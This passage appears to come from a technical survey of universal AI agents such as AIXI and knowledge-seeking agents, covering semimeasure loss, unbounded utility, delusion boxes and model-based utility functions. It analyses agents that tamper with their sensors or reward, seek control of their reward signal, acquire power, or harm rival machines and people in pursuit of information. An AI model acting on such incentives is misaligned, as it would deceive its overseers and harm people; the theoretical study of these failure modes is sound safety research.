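Reward maximisers face this choice too. Hutter's original definition of value counts only histories that continue to the end of the planning period. Leike illustrates the problem with an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the history, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and continues the history forever without further reward. An agent that uses the original definition chooses the second action, since it ignores all reward from histories that end. Later work uses a recursive definition, which counts rewards as they arrive.

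### The loss as a risk of death

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the probability of death. They prove that the recursive value of every policy stays the same if hypotheses send a special percept with reward 0 forever instead of stopping.

A general utility function has no such built-in value for death, so the designer has to specify one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each hypothesis and policy together determine exactly one probability distribution $P$ over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability that the history ends at $h$ equals the probability lost there. The expected utility is then

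$$V = \sum_{h \text{ finite}} P(h)\, u(h) \;+\; \int_{h \text{ infinite}} u(h)\, dP(h).$$

The values of $u$ on finite histories determine how hard the agent tries to stay alive. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent that valued death above survival would destroy itself as soon as it could, before improving itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

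The value of finite histories matters less as the agent grows older, at least on its usual course. If one hypothesis gives each step a 1 per cent risk of death and another makes the same predictions without that risk, the first loses 1 per cent of its weight relative to the second each time the agent survives a step. After 459 steps, its relative weight has fallen to about a hundredth of its initial value. The value of death still matters for actions the agent has never tried, which it may continue to consider deadly.

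### The loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a risk of death. A program may stop printing for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent. And a hypothesis in which someone smashes the robot's camera could keep predicting blank images instead of stopping.

One proposal is to treat the loss as ignorance instead. On this reading, some percept will follow, but the hypothesis does not specify how to divide the missing probability among the possibilities. It therefore represents a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it.

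The agent still needs a rule for choosing under this uncertainty. The Choquet integral, from the theory of imprecise probability, gives the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. For a bounded, non-negative utility function it is

$$\oint U\, d\nu \;=\; \int_0^\infty \nu(U \ge b)\, db \;=\; \min_{p \,\in\, \text{credal set}} \mathbb{E}_p[U].$$

The middle expression adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. If a win in the chess example is worth 1 and a loss 0, the least favourable distribution assigns the missing 0.1 to losing, and the move is worth 0.6. Solomonoff normalisation, which also treats the missing probability as ignorance, rescales the known probabilities to add up to 1. The move is then worth $0.6/0.9$, or about 0.67.

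The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also plan by comparing each choice's lowest expected value over a set of models, but these models contain an offset term as well as probabilities.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter compare the two readings in what they call the perilous environment. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the number of the action. Whenever it chooses 2, the history ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$.

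An agent that always chooses 1 is never at risk and collects $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \ldots = 1$. If it always chooses 2, it receives the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. When an ended history keeps only the rewards already received, as on the death reading, the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Action 1 is therefore better. The Choquet integral gives a different answer if 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, since the worst continuation then still pays 1 at every step. Let $W$ be the worst-case value of always choosing 2. With probability ½ the agent receives a discounted reward of 1 and faces the same situation again at half the weight. The remaining ½ goes to a continuation worth 1 in total. So

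$$W = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac12 W\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1, \qquad W = \tfrac43.$$

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, keeping the rewards so far | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards brings the worst-case value back to 2/3, even though the environment never sends a reward of 0. The least favourable distribution can now assign the missing probability to histories with no further reward, which have the same value as histories that have ended.

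Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the usual recursive value for every policy and environment. An agent that treats semimeasure loss as the chance of death then behaves the same as one that assumes the worst.

The two agents can behave in opposite ways when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0, a history that ends receives no further negative rewards, so Martin and colleagues' agent seeks death. The worst-case agent assumes that a reward of −1 will follow at every later step, so it avoids the action that ends the history. Subtracting 1 from every possible reward lowers the worst-case value of all policies by the same amount, so it does not change this agent's choices. The worst-case rule thus removes the odd dependence on the reward scale, but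 Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

The Choquet integral also equals an ordinary expected utility in which each finite history has the same utility as its worst infinite continuation. The death interpretation is more general, because under it the designer can give finite histories other utilities.

### What a program could approximate

No program can calculate AIXI's values exactly, but some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, although nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. The probabilities in AIXI's mixture have this property because running the programs for longer can only reveal more that print a given sequence of percepts.

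Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. Longer computation moves probability from the worst continuation to outcomes that are at least as good, so the estimates of this value never have to fall.

Under the death reading, in which a history ends when the program stops printing percepts, estimates of value may have to fall as computation continues. A program that seemed to have stopped may print another percept after a billion more steps, which lowers the estimated probability that the history ended. If the ended history was worth more than its continuation, the estimated value falls too. Negative rewards have this effect because further percepts can reduce the score. When all rewards are zero or negative, the estimates approach the usual value from above. With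 rewards of both signs, they can move in either direction.

Earlier results also relied on non-negative rewards. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter use them to prove that a nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its choice of action until it settles on a suitable one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. The result is limited to a nearly optimal agent because it is harder to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not improve this result, but it can help to prove that AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges to AIXI.

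### Utility without an upper limit

Unbounded utility causes a more basic failure. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) proves that no policy has a finite expected utility if the prior and the utility function meet certain conditions. The prior must give every computable environment a positive probability, and a program must be able to calculate a lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. AIXI-style weights, which depend on program length, meet these conditions. The utility function must depend only on the agent's percepts, and a program must be able to find percept sequences that guarantee at least any given amount of utility.

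For instance, a chess agent's utility could be the number of games it sees itself win before its first loss, or 0 if it never loses. For any number $N$, a program can output a sequence of images showing $N$ wins and then a loss.

The proof constructs environments that match everything the agent has seen and then send percepts worth at least the output of some computation, whatever the agent does. The largest number that programs of up to $n$ bits can output grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The lower bound on the environments' probabilities shrinks only at a computable rate. For infinitely many of these environments, therefore,

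$$P(\text{environment}) \times U(\text{percepts}) \ge 1.$$

A policy's expected utility is a sum over environments, and infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot add up to a finite number. If utility is unbounded only upwards, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined. The same environments appear in the sum for every policy, so the agent cannot compare policies in either case.

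de Blanc considers four ways out. The designer could make utility depend on more than percepts, choose an uncomputable utility function, or exclude some computable environments from the prior. The first of these only removes the proof's assumption and does not guarantee a finite answer. The simplest solution is to put a bound on utility, which guarantees that the expectation exists. Alex Mennen's *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, which defines utility on environment programs as well as histories, assumes a bound for the same reason. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition already implies one, because a continuous function on infinite histories is always bounded when the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

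### The goal as a free parameter

Many utility functions therefore define a universal agent, including some that make tampering worthwhile. The discounted sum of rewards is continuous, and so is a discounted score for camera images that show a checkmate. If the agent knows that it has a delusion box, the optimal policy for either function uses the box. A function that adds $2^{-t}$ for each step before the first use of the box is also admissible, but its optimal policy avoids the box. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Cole Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write down a function that is both safe and useful, and notes that the paper does not address that problem directly.

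Assigning the lowest utility to missing probability would offer only limited protection. Suppose that honest play has an expected utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that hypotheses with a tenth of the agent's total weight stop making predictions once it uses the box, while the rest predict a utility of 1. Even if the agent counts the missing tenth as 0, using the box has an expected utility of 0.9. The rule would keep the agent from using the box only if more than half of the probability went missing.

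## What does a knowledge-seeking agent do with its inputs?

A knowledge-seeking agent scores each percept by how much the agent learns from it, so no one has to send it rewards or define success at a task such as chess. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the design as a fully autonomous alternative to AIXI, which depends on whoever supplies its reward. The agent keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and planning method, and replaces only the utility function.

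### Three ways to score knowledge

Let $w_\nu$ be the agent's current weight for the environment $\nu$, and $\xi(e)$ the probability that its whole mixture gives to the next percept $e$. The literature contains three main utility functions:

$$u_{\text{square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{KL}}(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e).$$

The square and Shannon agents seek percepts they consider improbable. This makes sense if every hypothesis is a deterministic program, because a percept is then improbable only if programs with most of the weight predicted something else. When the percept arrives, the agent can discard those programs.

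*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the third function. The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$ measures how unsure the agent is about which hypothesis is right, and is 0 when the agent is certain. The utility of a percept is its information gain, the amount by which it reduces this entropy.

The agents take their names from their expected utilities:

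$$-\sum_e \xi(e)^2, \qquad -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

The first is a sum of squares and the second is Shannon's entropy. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_e \nu(e) \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$, which measures how far the predictions of one hypothesis, $\nu$, are from those of the mixture, $\xi$. The Kullback–Leibler agent therefore chooses actions for which its hypotheses predict different results.

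Suppose the chess agent faces an opponent who always answers 1. e4 in the same way. Hypothesis A, with weight 0.9, predicts 1…e5, and hypothesis B, with weight 0.1, predicts 1…c5. The agent can play 1. e4 or watch someone toss a coin beside the board. Both hypotheses describe the coin as fair. The expected utilities are:

| Action | Square | Shannon (bits) | Kullback–Leibler (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
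| Play 1. e4 for the first time | −0.82 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Play 1. e4 in a later game | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch the coin | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the mixture gives the two replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the square agent's expected utility is $-(0.81 + 0.01)$. The reply shows which hypothesis is right, reducing the Kullback–Leibler agent's uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0. A coin toss doesn't change the weights, because both hypotheses gave each side a probability of ½. The square and Shannon agents nevertheless prefer the coin, even after a thousand tosses.

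The reason is that Shannon's entropy has two parts:

$$-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

In a deterministic world the noise term is 0, so the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents agree on the expected utility of every action. When the world contains randomness, the Shannon agent counts that randomness as knowledge.

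A single percept can also make the Kullback–Leibler agent less certain. If a percept raised the weight of hypothesis B from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent's uncertainty would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, giving it a utility of −0.53. But its expected utility over all the percepts that might follow an action is never negative.

### Why the agent does not stay in the delusion box

A delusion box runs whatever program the agent sends it. If the program ignores the world and displays an invented image, the agent already knows what it will see. Every hypothesis that includes a working box predicts the same image, so the agent cannot rule any of them out, however strange the image is.

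Ring and Orseau make this argument with an agent that tries to maximise the utility $u(h) = -\rho(h)$ at a single point $m$ steps ahead, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history $h$. The agent can reduce $\rho(h)$ towards the weight of the true environment alone by observing the inner environment, whereas false images cannot reduce it below the combined weight of all environments with a box.

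In the earlier example of the prediction-seeker, these weights were $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-500}$. An agent that stays in the box can gain at most about 20 bits, while one that studies the world behind it can gain up to 500. The knowledge-seeker looks for the surprises that the prediction-seeker uses the box to avoid.

On Ring and Orseau's scale the advantage is tiny, because $-\rho(h)$ rises only from about −0.000001 to almost 0. The advantage still determines what the agent does, because the utility function contains nothing else. Even a small bonus for some other goal could outweigh it. Scoring each percept by its probability given the history, as the three functions above do, avoids this shrinking scale.

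Ring and Orseau's argument concerns the optimal, fully informed variant of the agent. This variant seeks knowledge even though it already knows its environment, because it computes its utility from the prior $\rho$ and uses the true environment only to predict which percepts will follow its actions. It therefore knows which actions would rule out the most hypotheses for an agent that started with that prior. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly, but do not prove it. A learner that wrongly believed it had nothing more to discover in the inner environment would have no reason to leave the box.

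They also claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. It has good reason to try the box, to learn what it does. Once it understands the box, it has no reason to avoid reversible changes. A program that turns the camera image into a photographic negative preserves all the information, so the agent gains as much from the negative as from the original.

The same reasoning applies to the piece of paper that Cohen's reward maximiser holds in front of the camera. If the knowledge-seeker assigned probability 0.1 to the model in which its percepts depend on what the camera sees, and 0.9 to the alternative, it would expect to gain 0.47 bits of information from the test. It would therefore run the test if it had nothing more informative to do. Whatever the result, it would have no reason to keep the paper there afterwards. It has an incentive to experiment on its inputs, but not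 to fix them at a favourable value.

Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeker whose code the environment can rewrite must also protect that code to keep choosing informative actions. Unlike the reward maximiser in the box, it does not become a pure survival agent. They illustrate this with a related agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever its next percept differs from its prediction. The agent must be intact to receive this utility, but staying intact does not guarantee a wrong prediction, so it still has to investigate the world.

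### Agents that watch noise

Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs. If the delusion box could instead display the output of a truly random device, the square and Shannon agents would have a reason to stay in it. They would not need a box if the world already contained a rich source of noise, such as a detuned television.

*AIXIjs* tests this in a 10-by-10 maze, with results averaged over 50 runs. A tile next to the starting position produces random percepts from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. The square and Shannon agents stayed to watch the noise instead of exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored the noise and explored the maze normally, because the random percepts did not change its beliefs.

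A second experiment used a maze without the special tile. Its only randomness came from a reward dispenser like the one in the thesis's sensor-tampering experiment. The agents had 200 steps to explore. Some started with a map and had to learn only where the dispenser was, while others had to learn about each tile separately. On average they visited the following shares of the reachable tiles:

| Agent | With a map | Without a map |
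|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Shannon | 65.9% | 72.7% |

An agent with a map had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. The Kullback–Leibler agent then wandered at random and reached a few more tiles, while the other two stayed at the dispenser because it was the only remaining source of noise. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 30 percentage points, because some agents found the dispenser almost immediately.

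Without a map, finding the dispenser gave the agents no information about the other tiles, so the Kullback–Leibler agent kept exploring. Its standard deviation was below one percentage point. The Shannon agent did worse than the square agent, probably because the planning algorithm must be given the highest possible utility. The Shannon agent's utility, $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, grows without bound as $\xi(e)$ approaches 0, so the programmer has to guess a limit, and a bad guess distorts the agent's plans.

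In the experiments with a map, the square and Shannon agents collected more reward than an AIXI-like reward maximiser with the same prior and planner, even though they were not trying to. They benefited because the source of noise was also the source of reward. But this does not explain why the reward maximiser did worse, and the thesis leaves that question open.

### What the agents learn, and what a program can compute

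Orseau and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler agent, unlike AIXI, learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, including in stochastic environments.

The square and Shannon agents have a guarantee only for deterministic computable environments, where the value of their behaviour, measured by their own utility functions, converges to the best they could achieve from their current situation. The Kullback–Leibler agent has a similar guarantee for stochastic environments as well.

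A knowledge-seeking agent can remain uncertain about the true environment however long it explores, because some false hypotheses agree with the true one about everything it has seen. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can refute it on Wednesday, but another version with a later date will always remain.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, examine how hard it is to compute what these agents should do. For a finite planning period, they prove that nearly optimal versions of the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents are limit computable, as a nearly optimal AIXI is. This means that a program can approach the agent's choice by repeated revision. For exactly optimal versions, they prove only that a program could do this if it could also ask an oracle whether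 any given program halts, which puts these versions one level higher in the hierarchy of incomputable problems. They suspect that this result cannot be improved.

The agents also need a suitable way to handle semimeasure loss. Leike and Hutter show what can go wrong with two equally weighted hypotheses and two actions:

- Action $\alpha$ distinguishes the hypotheses. The first predicts percept 0 with probability 0.1, and the second predicts percept 1 with probability 0.1. Both leave the other 0.9 unassigned.
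- Action $\beta$ teaches the agent nothing. Both hypotheses predict percept 0 with probability 0.5 and leave the rest unassigned.

If the Shannon agent uses these probabilities as they stand, it values the actions at

$$\alpha:\; -2 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.432 \qquad\qquad \beta:\; -0.5 \log_2 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The agent therefore chooses $\beta$, although under each hypothesis only one percept can follow, if any does. It mistakes the chance that the history ends for something it could learn. Normalisation corrects this, making $\alpha$ worth 1 bit and $\beta$ worth 0.

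If the missing 0.9 represents a risk of death, however, normalising makes the agent ignore that risk. The agent would value $\alpha$ at 1 bit even if it had only a one in ten chance of surviving to see the percept.

### The price of pure exploration

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence, because it does not deceive itself. But it does nothing for its designers except explore. When playing chess, for example, it would deliberately lose if the losing moves led to more informative replies. Bill Hibbard therefore looked for a remedy for self-deception that would suit agents with other goals. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent that found the reward dispenser early, left it, and discovered more than 90 per cent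 of the maze by step 440.

AIXI explores only when it expects to benefit, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises the reward maximiser's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so it stops trying action 1.

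A Kullback–Leibler agent with the same hypotheses would choose action 1 at every step, because it already knows what reward action 0 gives. If action 1 never gave any reward, the agent would forgo half a unit of reward at every step for the rest of its life. It would keep choosing action 1 because it would still gain a little information each time, and no other action would give it any.

### Exploration and destruction

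Exploration can also destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this for reward maximisers that explore enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment, the value of their behaviour converges to the best value still available to them. If the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to such an agent. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

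The proof has two steps. However often the agent has tried a course of action, some computable hypothesis predicts that the next attempt will bring maximal reward forever. The agent has to perform well if that hypothesis is true, so it must keep trying everything. If a repeatedly available course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most

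$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n,$$

which falls towards zero as the attempts continue. AIXI escapes the theorem because it may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable in a dangerous world.

The theorem applies to two agents that combine reward with knowledge-seeking. BayesExp normally follows AIXI's policy, but explores like the Kullback–Leibler agent whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq, the subject of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Both agents eventually perform as well as possible from their current situation, but an agent in an inescapable trap also meets that standard, because no action would improve its situation.

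The theorem does not cover a pure knowledge-seeker, which places no value on a hypothetical source of endless reward. Orseau and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. It avoids traps less reliably if it plans only a few steps ahead. With two steps left, the agent prefers an action that yields 3 bits and then destroys it to two safe actions that yield 1 bit each. It also cannot avoid a trap that none of its plausible hypotheses predicts.

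Other things in the world have even less protection. If the agent could learn 30 bits by taking apart a rival chess computer, or 20 bits by playing 20 games against it, it would take the computer apart. It would preserve the computer only if the games offered more information. The same calculation would apply to a human opponent or to the judge. People are complex and hard to predict, which gives the agent a reason to study them but not to treat them well.

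Some recent work suggests that a knowledge-seeking agent would also seek power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects AIXI's exploration with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what states follow. It argues that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open will acquire broad control over its environment, even when this brings no immediate reward. Control over laboratories, sensors and energy would let a knowledge-seeking agent run more experiments, so removing the reward signal does not remove the incentive to seek power.

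*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a different internal drive, called interactivity, for agents embedded in the world they act in. Interactivity depends on the algorithmic information that an agent's past inputs share with its future outputs, and does not aim at an accurate model of the world. Ring and Orseau's argument against staying in the delusion box depends on the value of learning about the inner environment, so it does not automatically extend to interactivity.

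Designers can also use information gain without making it the agent's goal. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, a reward maximiser that leaves all exploration to a trusted mentor. Like BoMAI, it provably comes to perform at least as well as its mentor, but unlike BoMAI, it plans for the long term. In a small test environment with a weak mentor and irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, because it maximises reward, it still has an incentive to take control of its reward signal.

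## How can utility be defined on a world model the agent has to learn?

Bill Hibbard's remedy for self-deception is meant for agents that need information about the world for some other goal, such as winning at chess. Under Hay's formula for the utility of a history, the designer had to specify how to infer the outcome from the history. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent works this out by learning a model of its environment, and the designer specifies which states of the model are good.

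### From the history to hidden states

The agent first chooses a model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. The candidates are finite programs that can make random choices, so a single program can represent a noisy world. Examples are Markov decision processes and dynamic Bayesian networks, in which the next value of each variable depends on a few other variables with fixed probabilities. Given the history $h$, the agent selects

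$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $|q|$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. For example, a program that sends 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. A program that predicted all three with certainty would replace the first program only if it were at most two bits longer.

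The agent then infers the hidden states. Call the chosen program $q_0$, and let $z$ be one possible sequence of its internal states. Write $a$ and $o$ for the actions and observations in $h$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* spells out the inference with Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid h, q_0) = \frac{P(o \mid z, a, q_0)\,P(z \mid a, q_0)}{\sum_{z'} P(o \mid z', a, q_0)\,P(z' \mid a, q_0)}.$$

Finally, the agent averages the utility of the possible state sequences:

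$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

It plans with this $u$ in the same way as any other agent in Ring and Orseau's framework.

Suppose the chess robot has learned a model that includes the position on the board, the camera and its own arm. The robot assigns probability 0.3 to the position being checkmate. With a clear view, the model predicts an image of checkmate with probability 0.99 if the position is checkmate and 0.01 if it is not. Seeing such an image raises the probability of checkmate to $0.297/0.304$, or about 0.98. But if the robot has just held a photograph of a checkmate in front of the lens, the model predicts the same image whatever the position is, so the probability stays at 0.3, and so does the utility. A utility function based on observations would have assigned the maximum utility to both images.

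The two cases differ only in the commands the robot sent, so the calculation must use the actions as well as the observations. The result is still a utility function over histories, but the designer no longer has to list the commands that interfere with the camera, because the robot learns from experience how its commands affect the relation between the board and the image.

*Model-based Utility Functions* gave no algorithm for finding the most probable program. Hibbard later proved in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that a finite search is enough. A program that lists the observations in a table, in order, reproduces the history with certainty. If that program takes $n$ bits, no longer program can be more probable, because longer programs have lower prior probability. The agent therefore only has to check programs of up to $n$ bits, but their number grows exponentially with $n$, which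 makes the search impractical.

### Before the model exists

The designer has to write the utility function before the model it refers to exists. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training phase, lasting until step $M$, in which it maximises a separate utility that makes it explore and learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility for this phase. Afterwards the agent switches to the model-based function. A designer with experience of similar environments might choose $M$ in advance, or the agent could switch once its model predicts well enough. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after step $M$, so Hibbard proposes that it alternate between the two functions.

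An agent can do damage while exploring to learn its world model, so *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* splits the work between agents. One agent only computes the model. It learns from a history supplied by many separate surrogate agents of about human ability, which act in the world and talk with people. The learning agent gains nothing by reporting a false model, because it scores models by how well they fit a history that is already complete. A different agent then uses the model to act.

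The designer also has to supply specifications, which are descriptions that an algorithm can match to parts of the model after training. A specification could be a text, a picture, a sound recording or a table of numbers. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. To use it, the agent has to find a part of its model that corresponds to John Smith, and then one that corresponds to his health. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not describe one. The match can fail because nothing in the model fits the description or because several things do. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps exploring in the hope of finding a match.

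How much the designer has to specify depends on what is known about the environment. Hibbard classes chess as completely known, so the designer can program the model and the utility function together. Specifications are meant for environments that are partly known, such as the physical world. If nothing is known about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard does not think a reward signal would solve this problem, because a designer who knows that the environment sends accurate rewards already knows something important about it. The chess robot's environment is partly known. The rules define checkmate exactly, but the robot's learned model has no labels showing which variables represent the board.

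### An agent that leaves its sensors alone

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three Boolean variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is true or false. They change according to these rules, where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99, \\ \text{the opposite} & \text{with probability } 0.01, \end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

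The agent has two sensors, one showing $s$ and the other showing $v$. It can overwrite both with any values, so it has a delusion box. At each step it also makes a guess, which doesn't affect the environment. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals $r$, the environment variable that neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise.

The agent has to discover this variable during training. Without noise, the sensor readings usually repeat every seven steps. Two Boolean variables have only four combinations, so they cannot produce a cycle of seven alone. If the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the readings usually continue as if it had never interfered, so the environment must store its position in the cycle separately from the sensors. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 candidates for the simplest possible explanation. The only ones that fitted were the true rules and a version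 of them that lists $r$ and $v$ in the opposite order. He argues from this that the agent will very probably learn the right model.

An agent that keeps looking always guesses correctly, because the current $r$ is the $s$ that it saw one step earlier. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts its success rate at 0.99, but the update rules give 1.) To see what happens to an agent that blinds itself, let $n_t$ be 1 if the noise flips $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and write true as 1 and false as 0. The rules then combine into

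$$r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = s_{t-2} \oplus s_{t-3} \oplus n_t.$$

Suppose the agent sees the state at step 0 and overwrites its sensors from step 1 onwards. It already knows $r_1$, because $r_1 = s_0$, but $r_2$ depends on the noise term $n_1$, $r_3$ on $n_2$, and $r_4$ on both $n_1$ and $n_3$. If $k$ noise terms affect one of these variables, the agent's best guess is correct when an even number of them are 1, which has probability $\tfrac12(1 + 0.98^k)$.

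| Step | Noise terms | Correct if blind | Correct if looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9802 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9706 | 1 |
| 71 | 40 | 0.72 | 1 |

The blind agent's success rate falls towards 0.5, the rate for random guessing. Even a single step of overwriting lowers its expected utility at the next step by 0.01. Overwriting gains the agent nothing, because its utility does not depend on the sensor readings. If its utility were instead 1 whenever the first sensor read "true", it would overwrite the sensor at every step and always score 1, while an agent that left the sensor alone would average 0.5 in the long run.

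In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable that its sensor does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. By Hibbard's calculation, an agent that observes the variable scores 0.875 on average, and one that always overwrites its sensor scores 0.5. However, the agent only needs to observe the variable when a new value appears, and could overwrite its sensor during the other three steps without lowering its score, because its model already predicts what the sensor would have shown.

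### What the examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He also notes that an agent has no motive to keep observing a deterministic world once it has learned an accurate model. If the noise in the first example were zero, a blind agent that knew the state would always guess correctly, so it would have no preference between looking and overwriting. Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

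Randomness alone does not guarantee a motive to look, though. Hibbard explains the examples by saying that agents need to sharpen their probabilities in order to maximise utility. This is true only if they can use the sharper probabilities to choose better actions. Suppose the chess robot's utility is the probability that the position is checkmate. If the same fixed model predicts the images and supplies the utility, then

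$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid h a)\; P(\text{mate} \mid h a o) = P(\text{mate} \mid h a).$$

On average, looking at the board does not change the probability the robot assigns to checkmate. The robot watches its opponent's moves because it has to choose replies. After its own last move, it has no reason either to look or to cover the lens. In Hibbard's first example, the agent bets on the hidden variable at every step, so new information is always useful. With a model-based utility function, the agent therefore gains nothing from false observations, but whether it has a reason to seek accurate ones depends on the task.

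The agent also needs a good model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that an inaccurate model would cause simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. But some model errors don't cause wrong predictions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that if a shorter program makes the same predictions as the true one, the agent will never choose the true one. The utility function then scores the shorter program's internal states, which may differ from the true program's.

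### Utility on the environment program

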